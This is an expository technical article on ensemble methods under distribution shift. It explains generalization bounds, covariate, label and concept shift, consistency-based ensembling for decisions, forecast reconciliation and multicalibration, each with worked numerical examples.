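# Combining Predictors When Deployment Data Differ from Training Data

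## Predictors, ensembles and the assumption that future data resemble past data

A predictor is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something unknown. For example, a mail filter takes a message and returns "spam" or "not spam", and a route planner takes the hour and the weather and returns a travel time for each road. Machine learning finds such rules from past cases with known outcomes. Different teams, methods and portions of data lead to different rules, so there is usually more than one candidate. The builder can keep the best one or combine several into an ensemble, a single rule that draws on all of them.

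Ensembles win most machine learning competitions, according to Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). There are also proofs that some ensembles perform at least as well as each of their members. These proofs assume that deployment data come from the same distribution as the data used to build the ensemble, which is hard to ensure.

### The batch setting and its guarantee

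Here x is the input (the description of a case) and y is the outcome. A loss function assigns each guess a number that measures how bad it was. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, but the choice depends on who uses the prediction and for what. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm. Missing a fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the value of the house, while a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. An alarm designed to treat the two mistakes as equal would be useless. The expected loss of a predictor is its average loss over the whole distribution of cases. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is its long-run error rate.

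In the batch setting, a learner receives one sample of n past cases with their outcomes and returns a predictor that stays fixed afterwards. The theory assumes that the cases in the sample are drawn independently from a single distribution, the training distribution P, and that future cases also come from P. The cases the predictor is used on come from the deployment distribution Q, so the second assumption is that Q equals P. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

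Nobody can observe the expected loss, but the learner can observe the sample loss, which is the average loss on the n cases at hand. The field's basic guarantee bounds the difference between the two. The argument for it has two steps.

Take one predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Its losses on the n cases are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and each has the expected loss as its mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded numbers, then applies: the probability that the sample loss falls short of the expected loss by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). That covers a single predictor. But a learner who has M of them will look at the sample and pick, and picking favours the lucky. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each: with enough poor archers in the line, one of them will hit the bull's eye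 by accident and get the place. So the second step adds up the M small probabilities of a misleading result (the union bound), which gives at most M·exp(−2nε²) for the chance that the sample flatters even one of the predictors that badly. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε yields the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all M predictors at once,

expected loss ≤ sample loss + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ).

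For 100 predictors, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00038, and the square root of that is 0.0195. A predictor that errs on 8% of the sample therefore has an expected error rate below 10%, with 95% confidence, however the learner chose it from the hundred. With only one predictor the margin would be 0.012, and with a million it would be 0.029. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this logarithm as the penalty for searching over the set, and the penalty is small. Reducing the sample to 1,000 cases has a much larger effect, widening the margin for a hundred predictors to 0.062.

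The 10,000 cases must be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to train any of the hundred predictors. Seldin is strict about this and points out that selection can also happen across laboratories. When many research groups try their methods on the same public dataset and publish the best results, M should count every attempt by every group, but no one keeps that count.

### Where the proof uses the assumption

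Of the two assumptions, independence is the one that makes the average stabilize as the sample grows. Without it, even a very large sample may carry almost no information. For example, if a fair coin is flipped once, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, and the result is copied 10,000 times, the average is either 0 or 1, so it is off by 0.5 from the true mean of 0.5.

The assumption that Q equals P enters in a phrase that is easy to read past, the one saying that each loss in the sample has "the expected loss" as its mean. The cases in the sample are draws from P, so that mean is the expected loss under P, and under no other distribution. What the user cares about is the expected loss under Q. Splitting it up shows what the theorem covers:

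loss under Q = sample loss + (loss under P − sample loss) + (loss under Q − loss under P).

The margin of 0.0195 is a limit on the first bracket. The second bracket does not depend on n, so it would be as large with ten million training cases as with ten thousand.

Suppose a camera system errs on 2% of daytime images and 40% of night images, and 5% of the training images show night scenes. Its expected error rate under P is 3.9%, and a sample of 10,000 images would typically certify an upper bound of just under 6%. Under Q, where half of the images show night scenes, its error rate is 21%. A rival system that errs on 6% of daytime images and 10% of night images has an error rate of 6.2% under P and 8% under Q. A large sample from P would almost certainly rank the rival lower, which is correct for P but wrong for Q.

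Everyday violations are easy to find. Seldin mentions a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe a spam filter trained on someone's office mail and then applied to the same person's private mailbox, where it classifies ordinary letters from friends as suspicious. In a more awkward case, the predictor itself causes the shift. Past data may well predict congestion on a network link, but Seldin notes that once an operator reroutes traffic because of the prediction, the prediction is no longer valid. Even careful testing before deployment will not catch this, since the change begins with deployment.

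### Ways of combining predictors

The simplest ensembles take the average of their members' predictions for numbers and a vote for categories, returning the answer most members give. Either can be weighted so that members with a better record count for more. Another kind of ensemble picks one member for each input and follows only that member. In the method from *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization* (Globus Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), each model recommends an action and predicts that action's payoff, and the ensemble takes the action with the highest predicted payoff.

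A majority vote shows why combining predictors can help. If three predictors each err on 20% of cases, and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in only 10.4% of cases. The gain comes entirely from errors that don't coincide, so if the three always err together, the vote gains nothing. Voting can also increase the error rate. Suppose each pair of the three errs together on its own separate 20% of cases. Each predictor is then wrong 40% of the time, while the majority is wrong 60% of the time. Seldin proves that the expected loss of a weighted vote never exceeds twice the weighted average of its members' expected losses.

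An ensemble is itself a predictor, so the guarantee above applies to it. If the builder fixes the weights in advance, the ensemble counts as one more candidate among the M. If the weights are learned from the sample, the ensemble may look accurate by chance, and because weights can vary continuously, there are infinitely many candidates and ln M is useless. Seldin's textbook replaces ln M with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here between the learned weights and weights chosen beforehand. For a builder who starts from equal weights on M predictors, this quantity is never larger than ln M. Learning the weights therefore weakens the guarantee only a little, provided that deployment data also come from P. But the weights that suit P depend on how accurate the members are and how their errors overlap under P, and both may be different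 under Q.

### Three kinds of shift

The statement that the data have changed is too vague to act on. The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y can be factored as P(x)·P(y|x), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of outcomes given the input, or as P(y)·P(x|y), the distribution of outcomes times the distribution of inputs given the outcome. The usual names for shifts identify which factor changes and which stays the same.

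In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the relation P(y|x) does not. The camera system is one example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a purer one, in which a vision model is trained only on daytime images and then used at night. What counts as a pedestrian does not change after dark, but the images are of a kind that was rare or absent in training. If they were completely absent, the training data provide no information about them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates this with a dataset for predicting coffee quality that happens to contain no cheap coffees, so no method can learn from it how good the cheap ones are.

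In a label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, P(y), change, while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(x|y), stay the same. This fits situations where the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of prevention that lowers the rate of an infection. Fewer people have it, but those who do show the same symptoms as before. The old predictor no longer works, because P(y|x) also changes. Suppose 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a fever. When a fifth of the population is infected, a patient with a fever has a two-thirds probability of being infected. When prevention has lowered the infection rate to 2%, that probability is about one in seven. Anyone who knows the new infection rate can calculate the new P(y|x).

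In a concept shift, the relation P(y|x) itself changes, and there is no such rule to recover it. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-light controller that observes the number of vehicles in each lane. After traffic patterns change, the same count can lead to a very different situation over the next few minutes than it did in the training data. Some works, including *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), reserve the term for cases in which the distribution of inputs stays unchanged. The looser usage suits deployment better, because the inputs and the relation can change together. Under the strict definition, however, monitoring the inputs cannot reveal the shift, so detecting it requires observed outcomes. This may partly explain why, as *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025)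 observes, existing work deals mostly with covariate shift and label shift, where one factor remains fixed and the method can rely on it.

### What the builder learns after deployment

The online adversarial setting does not assume that the data come from any distribution. A method predicts outcomes one at a time and sees each one after predicting it. The outcomes may follow any sequence, including one that a spammer has designed to defeat a spam filter. Guarantees in this setting are relative to a set of comparison strategies. They limit regret, the total amount by which the best of those strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the method.

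The problem that Globus Harris and colleagues left open in 2025 lies between this setting and the batch setting. They can combine predictors into an ensemble that provably improves on its members, but the proof holds only while deployment data have the same distribution as training data. They think the construction could also be carried over to the online setting, though the resulting algorithms would be mainly of theoretical interest. They ask for a practical method of combining predictors that stays reliable under several kinds of data shift.

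How much of this is attainable depends heavily on what the builder learns after deploying the ensemble. Redko and colleagues sort the known impossibility results for learning under shift along similar lines, by whether the learner has no data from the new distribution, only inputs, or both inputs and outcomes. A manufacturer who ships a predictor inside a device may never receive any data back, and must then choose in advance a combination that is robust to whatever deployment distributions seem possible. A hospital sees every new scan the day it is made, but the confirmed diagnosis may take months, so it can detect that its patients have changed but not whether the old relation between scan and disease still holds. A route planner receives the true travel time within the hour and can shift its weights toward whichever predictor has recently been most accurate.

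## Combining models for a decision when the data distribution stays fixed

Many predictions matter only because someone acts on them. An investor forecasts returns to choose a portfolio, and a driver forecasts congestion to choose a route. Globus Harris and colleagues designed their ensembles for someone who has several models that give different forecasts and lead to different actions, and who wants a rule that does better than any of them. They give two such rules, each with a proven bound on its average payoff. The bounds assume that Q equals P, so every average and probability below refers to P.

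### From predictions to actions

Each case x comes with an unknown list y of d numbers, such as the returns of d assets or the travel times on d road segments, each at most M in absolute value. An action u is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. In a portfolio, these are the shares of money in each asset, and on a road network, they are 1 for segments on the route and 0 for the rest. The payoff is the inner product u·y = u₁y₁ + … + u_d y_d. For travel times, the driver wants the smallest total instead of the largest, which makes no essential difference. Constraints such as a budget, a limit on risk or the requirement that the segments form a path determine which actions are feasible. The builder must know the constraints, but they can take any form.

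A model h predicts the list h(x), and an optimization routine then finds the feasible action with the highest predicted payoff. Together they form a policy, π_h. The model predicts a payoff of π_h(x)·h(x) for that action, while the user receives π_h(x)·y.

A model's self-assessed payoff can differ substantially from the payoff the user gets. Suppose d = 2 and the only feasible actions are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Cases fall into two equally likely regions, R1 and R2. Action a has a payoff of 0.8 in R1 and 0.4 in R2, and action b has a payoff of 0.5 in both. A model predicts 0.7 for a and 0.75 for b everywhere, so it always recommends b, with a self-assessed payoff of 0.75. The user gets 0.5, but would have averaged 0.6 by always choosing a.

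### Why the highest self-assessed payoff misleads

A natural rule for combining models is to follow, in each case, the one that predicts the highest payoff for its chosen action. This rule favors models that exaggerate their payoffs, whether or not their actions are good. Suppose the builder in the example has a second model that predicts 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b, which are the correct averages. The rule never follows this model because its highest prediction, 0.6, is below the first model's 0.75.

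An ensemble that follows the model with the highest estimate can overestimate the value of its decisions even after each model's overall bias has been removed. Suppose two models each recommend an action with a true value of 0.5, and each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate that value by 0.2, independently of the other. In three cases out of four at least one of them overestimates, so the higher estimate averages 0.6. With ten models the highest estimate averages almost 0.7, but the chosen action is still worth 0.5. To prevent this error, each model's predictions have to be right on average over the cases in which the ensemble follows that model.

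### Consistency on an event

An event C is a set of cases, such as "all cases in which model 3 has the highest self-assessed payoff". A model h is α-consistent on C if, for every entry of the list,

Pr(C) · | average of y − h(x) over C | ≤ α.

The condition is looser for rare events. With α = 0.0001, it allows an average error of 0.0002 on an event that covers half of all cases, and 0.01 on an event that covers one case in a hundred. The condition is also much weaker than requiring accurate predictions. Predicting (0.6, 0.5) everywhere is perfectly consistent on the event "all cases", although the prediction for a is wrong in both regions.

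Globus Harris and colleagues use events that depend on the recommended action. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into buckets of width w. Each event is the set of cases in which a particular entry of the action falls into a particular bucket, so a policy whose actions have d entries has d/w events. Events about single entries are enough because the payoff is a sum over entries. For example, 30 road segments can form more than a billion subsets, but they need only 60 events, two for each segment (on the route or not on the route).

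If h is α-consistent on the events of a policy π, then the averages of π(x)·h(x) and π(x)·y differ by at most 2d√(αM), so h can be used to estimate the payoff of π. Each event C restricts one entry of the action to a bucket of width w. If the entry were constant on C, the error in its payoff would be that constant times the average prediction error, which is at most α after weighting by Pr(C). The d/w events together therefore contribute at most αd/w. The entry can actually differ from the middle of its bucket by up to w/2, which adds at most wMd to the error. Choosing w = √(α/M) makes both terms equal to d√(αM).

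When the policy π is the model's own, the model's predicted payoff is correct on average, up to the same margin. Globus Harris and colleagues call such a model self-consistent. In the published version, they give this property as much weight as the gain in payoff, because a user can then rely on the predicted long-run payoff even when individual predictions are poor.

### The update step, and why it stops

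To make a model consistent, the builder finds an event on which the model violates the condition, computes the average error Δ of its predictions there, and adds Δ to the prediction for every case in the event. The builder repeats these steps until no violation remains.

In the two-action example, the model recommends b everywhere, so the event "the model recommends b" contains all cases. The average payoffs of a and b are 0.6 and 0.5, and the model predicts 0.7 and 0.75, so Δ is (−0.1, −0.25). After the update, the model predicts (0.6, 0.5) and recommends a. Its self-assessed payoff is now 0.6, which is also the user's average payoff as long as the two regions stay equally common.

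One update was enough here, but in general events overlap, so a correction on one can spoil another. The policy also changes as the predictions change, and with it the events. To show that the process cannot run in circles, the proof tracks the squared error of h, which is the average of (h₁(x) − y₁)² + … + (h_d(x) − y_d)². An update on C changes it only inside C. For a single entry, with h for the old prediction, the reduction in a given case is

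(h − y)² − (h + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − h) − Δ².

The builder chose Δ to equal the average of y − h over C, so the average reduction over C is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². The squared error therefore falls by exactly Pr(C)·(Δ₁² + … + Δ_d²). In the example this is 0.1² + 0.25² = 0.0725.

The builder updates only when some entry of Δ is larger than α/Pr(C) in absolute value. Each update therefore lowers the squared error by more than Pr(C)·(α/Pr(C))² = α²/Pr(C), which is at least α². If payoffs and starting predictions lie between 0 and M, the squared error starts at dM² or less, and it can never become negative. The process must stop after at most

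dM²/α²

updates. (If payoffs can be as low as −M, the starting error can be four times as large, and so can the bound.) The number of events does not appear in the bound, and nothing in the argument requires the events to stay the same from one update to the next. That is what allows the builder to use events that depend on the model's current recommendations.

### The white-box method

In the white-box method, the builder can see and change the predictions of all k models. Each model has to be consistent on events that combine two conditions: an entry of its own action falls into a given bucket, and a given model has the highest self-assessed payoff. Corrections change the self-assessed payoffs, so the builder recomputes the events and corrects again. Each model has its own squared error, and the argument above applies to each of them, so the total number of updates is at most k·dM²/α².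 The finished ensemble follows the corrected model with the highest self-assessed payoff, as in the naive rule, but the selection no longer introduces a bias. The guarantee is that

average payoff of the ensemble ≥ average of the highest self-assessed payoff − 2d√(αkM).

The factor k appears under the root because there are k times as many events whose errors can add up. The right-hand side compares the models case by case, so it can be much larger than the average payoff of the best single model. Suppose one corrected model's self-assessed payoff is 0.8 in half of the cases and 0.2 in the other half, and a second model's payoffs are reversed. Each model earns 0.5 on average, while the ensemble earns 0.8 minus the margin. Another guarantee limits the loss from systematically following the wrong model. If the builder replaced each model i with another model j wherever the ensemble follows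 i, the average payoff would rise by at most 4d√(αkM), even if the builder chose j separately for each i with hindsight.

These guarantees compare the ensemble with the corrected models. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a correction always improves squared error but can make a policy worse. This can happen even with a single model. In the following case, b yields 0.5 everywhere and the model predicts this correctly from the start, so only its predictions for a matter.

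| Kind of case | Share of cases | True payoff of a | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4875 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2375 |

At first the model recommends a in kinds 1 and 2 and b in kind 3, which is the best possible policy and earns 0.56. Where it recommends a, its predictions for a are too high by 0.15 on average, so the update lowers both, to 0.45 and 0.85. The prediction for kind 1 is now below 0.5, so the model switches to b there. Two more corrections, one for kind 2 and one for kinds 1 and 3 together, remove the remaining violations and give the last column. The squared error has fallen from 0.018 to about 0.003, but the policy now earns 0.54. It earns less because the first update lowered kind 1's prediction, which was correct, along with kind 2's incorrect prediction in the same event.

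### The black-box method

A builder may not have access to predictions. A commercial service may reveal only its recommendations, and some policies come from training methods that never predict payoffs. The black-box method needs only the actions recommended by k policies, π₁ to π_k. The builder keeps one predictive model h, which can start as a very crude model such as the average of past payoffs, and makes it consistent on the events of h's own policy and of all k given policies. Because only one model is corrected, dM²/α² updates are enough for any number of policies.

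The ensemble's policy is π_h, the best action according to h. Its guarantee takes three steps:

average payoff of π_h
≥ h's estimate for π_h − 2d√(αM)
≥ h's estimate for π_i − 2d√(αM)
≥ average payoff of π_i − 4d√(αM).

The outer steps hold because h is consistent on the events of both policies. The middle step holds because π_h always takes the action with the highest value under h, so π_i cannot have a higher value under h. The argument holds regardless of how good the given policies are. The black-box method also protects against the loss in the table above, because the original policy is one of the π_i and its events stay on the list. A white-box builder could get the same protection by adding the events of the original policies, which would not change the bound on the number of updates.

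In the two-action example, if the given policies are "always a" and "always b", their events cover either all cases or none. The single update to (0.6, 0.5) is therefore enough, and the ensemble earns 0.6, as much as the better of the two policies. A third policy that recommends b in R1 and a in R2 chooses the worse action in both regions and earns 0.45, less than either of the others. But its events separate R1 from R2, so making the predictions consistent on those events changes them to (0.8, 0.5) in R1 and (0.4, 0.5) in R2. The ensemble then recommends a in R1 and b in R2 and earns 0.65. A policy that recommends the wrong actions can therefore still improve the ensemble if it distinguishes between cases that call for different actions.

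Globus Harris and colleagues also state a stronger result, that within each event the ensemble does at least as well as every given policy, up to a margin. The proof has a gap, because it replaces the ensemble's action with the middle of a bucket when only the other policy's action is sure to lie in that bucket. The following four equally likely kinds of case show that the result is false as stated. Again b yields 0.5 everywhere, and h predicts this correctly.

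| Given policy recommends | Ensemble recommends | h's prediction for a | True payoff of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| b | b | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a | a | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a | b | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The errors cancel on every event the method checks, whether it groups the rows by the first column or the second. Overall, the ensemble earns 0.55 and the given policy 0.5, as the three-step argument requires. But when the given policy recommends b, the ensemble earns only 0.45, while the policy earns 0.5. Making h consistent on combinations of the two policies' events would fix this and preserve the overall guarantee, again without changing the bound on the number of updates.

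### How tight the bounds are

With M = 1, d = 2 and α = 0.0001, the black-box method uses buckets 0.01 wide. The finished model's self-assessed payoff is within 0.04 of its actual average payoff, and the ensemble earns at most 0.08 less than the best of the given policies. This takes 200 million updates in the worst case. With five models, the white-box method earns at most about 0.089 less than the highest self-assessed payoff and takes a billion updates in the worst case. Halving either the 0.08 or the 0.089 margin requires an α a quarter as large, which multiplies the worst-case number of updates by sixteen.

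These are worst cases. The 2024 version of the paper, unlike the published one, reports experiments that finish far sooner. Globus Harris and colleagues generated artificial data with 20 features and payoff lists of four entries, which depended linearly on the features with some noise. They trained the starting models on 10,000 cases and gave each a narrow speciality. In two experiments, each of four models predicted one entry well and used the average for the others. In the other two, each of five models predicted well for one of five groups of cases and used averages elsewhere. For each kind of speciality, they tried one set of constraints resembling a portfolio with limited variance and another with simple caps on sums of entries.

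Both methods ended with a higher payoff than the best starting policy in all four experiments. The white-box method reached the best possible payoff in three of them and came very close in the fourth. The black-box method did less well, and in the experiment with entry specialists and the variance limit it improved only marginally on the starting policies. It took 3.8 minutes there, compared with 83 minutes for the white-box method. Nearly all of the time goes into solving the optimization problem again after predictions change, which the white-box method must do for every model.

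The near-perfect payoffs should be read with some caution. Because of the cost, the corrections used only 400 cases, and the paper mentions no separate test sample for the payoffs it plots. The best possible payoff in these plots is what someone who already knew the outcomes would get. With noisy outcomes, no predictor should be able to match that on new cases unless the noise is too small to affect the best action. Part of the white-box method's advantage may therefore come from fitting the 400 cases. In the experiments, the method improved the models by making them alike. After the first rounds of correction, they recommended nearly the same actions in each case, so by the end it hardly mattered which one the ensemble followed.

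### Reconciling two forecasts

Disagreement between predictors can also define the events directly. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) consider two models that forecast the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will fall ill. They show that if the models are about equally accurate overall but differ on many individuals, at least one of them can be improved.

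Suppose the forecasts differ by more than ε on a share α of the cases. Either the cases where the first forecast is higher or those where the second is higher make up at least α/2 of all cases. Within that group, the average forecasts are at least ε apart, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more away from the actual frequency of the outcome. One can tell which from data, and shifting that model's forecasts in the group by their average error to remove it lowers the model's squared error by at least (α/2)·(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The procedure repeats this until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the cases. It rounds each correction to a grid, which can halve the reduction, so the number of rounds is at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two initial squared errors.

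The rounding makes it possible to prove that the result holds beyond the sample, because it leaves only finitely many possible corrections in each round. The number of rounds is also limited, so the procedure can produce only finitely many pairs of models. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply to all of them, as they do to a fixed list of predictors. The required number of fresh cases grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²) and does not depend on how complicated the original models are.

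In practice the procedure takes far fewer rounds than the bound suggests. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models from five public datasets on topics such as income, credit and criminal recidivism, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. The bounds for these runs ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds, but every run stopped within seven. In nearly all cases no disagreement above ε remained.

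Behzad and colleagues also merged larger sets of models by reconciling one pair after another. The merged model's squared error was on average 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote, but on the one dataset with numerical outcomes, a plain average of the predictions did better. As they replaced more of the models with random guessers, the merged model stayed accurate much longer than the vote or the average. Their theorem bounds the difference in squared error between two reconciled models by 4ε + 3α. With the settings used in the experiments, this bound is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too loose to guarantee robustness, so the evidence for robustness comes only from the experiments.

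Agreement does not mean that the models are right. Roth and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who knows only the date and predicts a 50% chance of rain every day. If rain falls on half of the days with no pattern in the dates, two such forecasters agree perfectly, and no one can determine from data on past rain whether each day's weather was random or settled in advance. This procedure, too, depends on a common distribution. The two parties must agree on the data or on how to sample them, and each correction uses the frequency of the outcome under that distribution. Roth and colleagues note that if the sample misrepresents the population, the models can agree on 99% of the sampling distribution and still disagree about many people.

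### The limits the authors state

Besides the open question of distribution shift, Globus Harris and colleagues name computation time as a limit. They consider the white-box method slow even when the distribution stays fixed, and would regard a faster method with similar guarantees as an important improvement. The averages that make the corrections valid may change after deployment, so a practical method for handling distribution shift has to deal with both that change and the slow computation.

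## How the guarantee fails when deployment data change

A model's average error on an event depends on how common each kind of case is, so a covariate shift alone can make a consistent model inconsistent, even if the predictions and outcomes for each kind stay the same.

### The same errors with different weights

The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) measures how much more frequent an input is in deployment than in training. If a kind of case makes up 1% of the training data and 3% of the deployment data, its ratio is 3. Under a covariate shift, weighting each case by w(x) turns an average under P into the corresponding average under Q. For the errors of a model h on an event C, this gives

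Pr_Q(C) · (average of y − h(x) over C under Q) = average under P of w(x) · 1_C(x) · (y − h(x)),

where 1_C(x) is 1 for cases in C and 0 for all others. Consistency under P limits the right-hand side without the factor w(x). Once that factor is there, errors that used to cancel may no longer do so.

In the two-action example, the corrected model predicts 0.6 for a everywhere, while a pays 0.8 in R1 and 0.4 in R2. The errors of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel under P, where the two regions are equally common. Now suppose that Q puts 90% of cases in R2. The density ratio is 0.2 in R1 and 1.8 in R2, and the average error becomes

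0.5 · 0.2 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 1.8 · (−0.2) = −0.16.

The payoffs within each region are the same as before. The ensemble still recommends a, with a self-assessed payoff of 0.6, but the user gets only 0.44. The uncorrected model would have done better because it recommended b, which always earns 0.5 on average under Q. The correction that raised the payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 under P therefore lowers it from 0.5 to 0.44 under Q.

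A smaller shift can make the payoff estimate wrong without changing which action is better. With 70% of cases in R2, action a yields 0.52 and is still the better choice, but the self-assessed payoff is 0.08 too high. Action b becomes better only when R2 makes up more than 75% of cases.

Globus Harris and colleagues state their payoff results for a single distribution. The proof for the black-box method relies on this twice, when it replaces the actual average payoff with the model's estimate, once for the ensemble and once for a given policy. Either replacement can fail after a shift. The step between them compares the two estimates and holds in each individual case, so it still holds after any shift. In the example, the model's estimate for "always b" is still correct under Q, but its estimate for the ensemble is off by 0.16. To restore the guarantee, the builder therefore only needs predictions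 whose errors also average to nearly zero under Q, on the same events as before.

### Why a bounded density ratio is not enough

If the density ratio is never larger than B, the expected loss under Q is at most B times the expected loss under P, because losses are never negative. In the earlier camera example, night scenes became ten times as common, so B is 10, and the 21% error rate under Q is well within the limit of 39%. A predictor with a very small loss under P will still have a fairly small loss after a moderate shift.

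There is no such limit for an average error, because it can be zero even when the individual errors are large. In the two-action example, the ratio never exceeds 1.8, but the average error grows from 0 to 0.16 in absolute value, which is more than any multiple of 0.

What matters is whether the shift is related to the errors. The density ratio averages to 1 under P, so if the errors average to zero under P, their average under Q equals the average under P of

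(w(x) − 1) · (y − h(x)).

This is the covariance of the density ratio and the errors. A large shift causes no bias if it is unrelated to the errors, but even a small shift causes some bias if it makes cases where the model overestimates more common. For example, when 55% of cases are in R2, the ratio is at most 1.1 and the average error is 0.02.

### Making the predictor consistent on each region

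A builder who expects the proportions of R1 and R2 to change can make the predictor consistent on each region separately. The predictor then outputs (0.8, 0.5) in R1 and (0.4, 0.5) in R2, and the ensemble recommends a in R1 and b in R2.

| | Self-assessed payoff under P | Actual payoff under P | Self-assessed payoff under Q | Actual payoff under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent on all cases together | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
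| Consistent on R1 and R2 separately | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always b, for comparison | – | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The payoff still falls after the shift because the cases where a is very good have become rare, but the self-assessed payoff falls with it. The same holds for any other proportions of the two regions, and the builder does not need to know them in advance. The density ratio is constant within each region, so it only scales that region's average error, which is zero.

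To keep the full guarantee for the ensemble, the builder has to make the model α-consistent on every intersection of a policy's event with a region. If only the proportions of the regions change, the model is then also consistent on the policy's events under Q, with α multiplied by the sum of the regions' density ratios. In the example, this sum is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2, so with the same α and bucket width as before, the ensemble's maximum shortfall relative to the best given policy rises from 0.08 to 0.12. The additional events do not change the bound on the number of updates.

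### Universal adaptability

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general method for estimating averages in new populations. Its motivating example is an analyst who has patient records from one hospital and wants to draw conclusions about patients elsewhere. The standard approach is propensity score reweighting. For each input, the analyst estimates the probability that a case with that input comes from the original hospital rather than the new population, converts that probability into a density ratio, and uses the ratios to weight the original outcomes. The analyst needs inputs from the new population before starting the estimation and has to repeat the process for every new population.

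Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor p on the original data and average its predictions over the inputs of whichever population is of interest. The error of this estimate is

average of y − p(x) under Q = average under P of w(x) · (y − p(x)).

The builder does not know w in advance, but can choose a large class of candidate weighting functions. The builder then corrects the predictor until its errors, weighted by any function in the class, average to at most α in absolute value. This is a form of multicalibration, which fairness researchers developed to prevent systematic errors for subgroups of people. A subgroup corresponds to a weighting function that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Multicalibration usually also requires the errors to average out at each level of the prediction, but the main result of Kim and colleagues does not need this.

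A predictor is universally adaptable if, for every deployment population Q, its estimate is at most slightly worse than the estimate from reweighting with the best-fitting propensity score in a chosen class. This guarantee is relative, so both estimates may be far off if no score in the class gives weights close to the actual density ratio. The guarantee also assumes that the relation between input and outcome is the same in the training and deployment populations.

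The builder does not need to list the subgroups by hand. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes the MCBoost algorithm, which fits a regression that predicts the current errors from the inputs, then checks on separate data whether the fitted function is still correlated with the errors. If the correlation is larger than α, the algorithm adjusts the predictions along that function and repeats. Otherwise it stops. *Multi-CATE* uses this approach to estimate treatment effects under unknown covariate shifts.

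### From averages to individual predictions

Predictions can be correct on average for the new population and still have large errors for individuals. *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) considers the squared distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for each input. Under a covariate shift, the average of this distance under Q equals an average under P in which each error is multiplied by the density ratio and by the difference between the prediction and the true average outcome. The class of weighting functions must therefore depend on the predictions as well as the inputs, which makes it more complicated.

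*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a multicalibrated predictor can be nearly as accurate as the best possible predictor for every covariate shift in a chosen set, under two assumptions about the class of weighting functions. First, multiplying a function in the class by one of the possible density ratios must give another function in the class. Second, if the best predictor clearly beats a constant on a large enough set of cases, the class must contain a function that also does so on that set.

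For a predictor with m distinct values, this theorem requires a mean squared calibration error of at most γ⁶/(256m²) to bring the squared error within 3γ of the optimum. With ten values and a margin of 3γ = 0.03, that limit is about 4 · 10⁻¹⁷. No realistic sample could confirm that a predictor meets it.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) gives a bound for a class that only approximately contains the density ratio. Suppose that outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, that only the mix of inputs changes, and that the predictor is multicalibrated under P for every product of a candidate density ratio and a subgroup. Then it is also multicalibrated under Q for the subgroups, with a tolerance of α plus the root-mean-square difference between the true density ratio and the closest candidate. The products play the same role as the combinations of regions and policy events above.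 Ye and Li extend their bound on the error of the estimated average to training data pooled from several sources, each with its own density ratio.

### What the protection costs

The events must capture the shift, but they are chosen before it happens. Suppose R2 contains dry and wet days in equal numbers, and action a yields 0.7 on dry days and 0.1 on wet ones. Its average is 0.4, as before, so a predictor that is consistent on R1 and R2 still recommends b throughout R2. If dry days come to make up 90% of R2, a would average 0.64 there, while the ensemble still averages 0.5. The ensemble's estimate of its own payoff is still correct, but it does worse in R2 than the policy "always a" because it underestimates that policy's payoff.

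A regression that finds the events automatically helps only if it is flexible enough. In simulations, Ye and Li started from a linear model or a random forest and tested the corrected predictors on subgroups and shifts that they had not specified during correction. Corrections that used decision trees reduced both bias and squared error much more than constant or linear ones. But no method noticeably reduced the bias when the data for both the original model and the correction lacked the two variables that defined the subgroups. Using more groups improved calibration but, even without a shift, could slightly increase the overall squared error, particularly when the groups were small.

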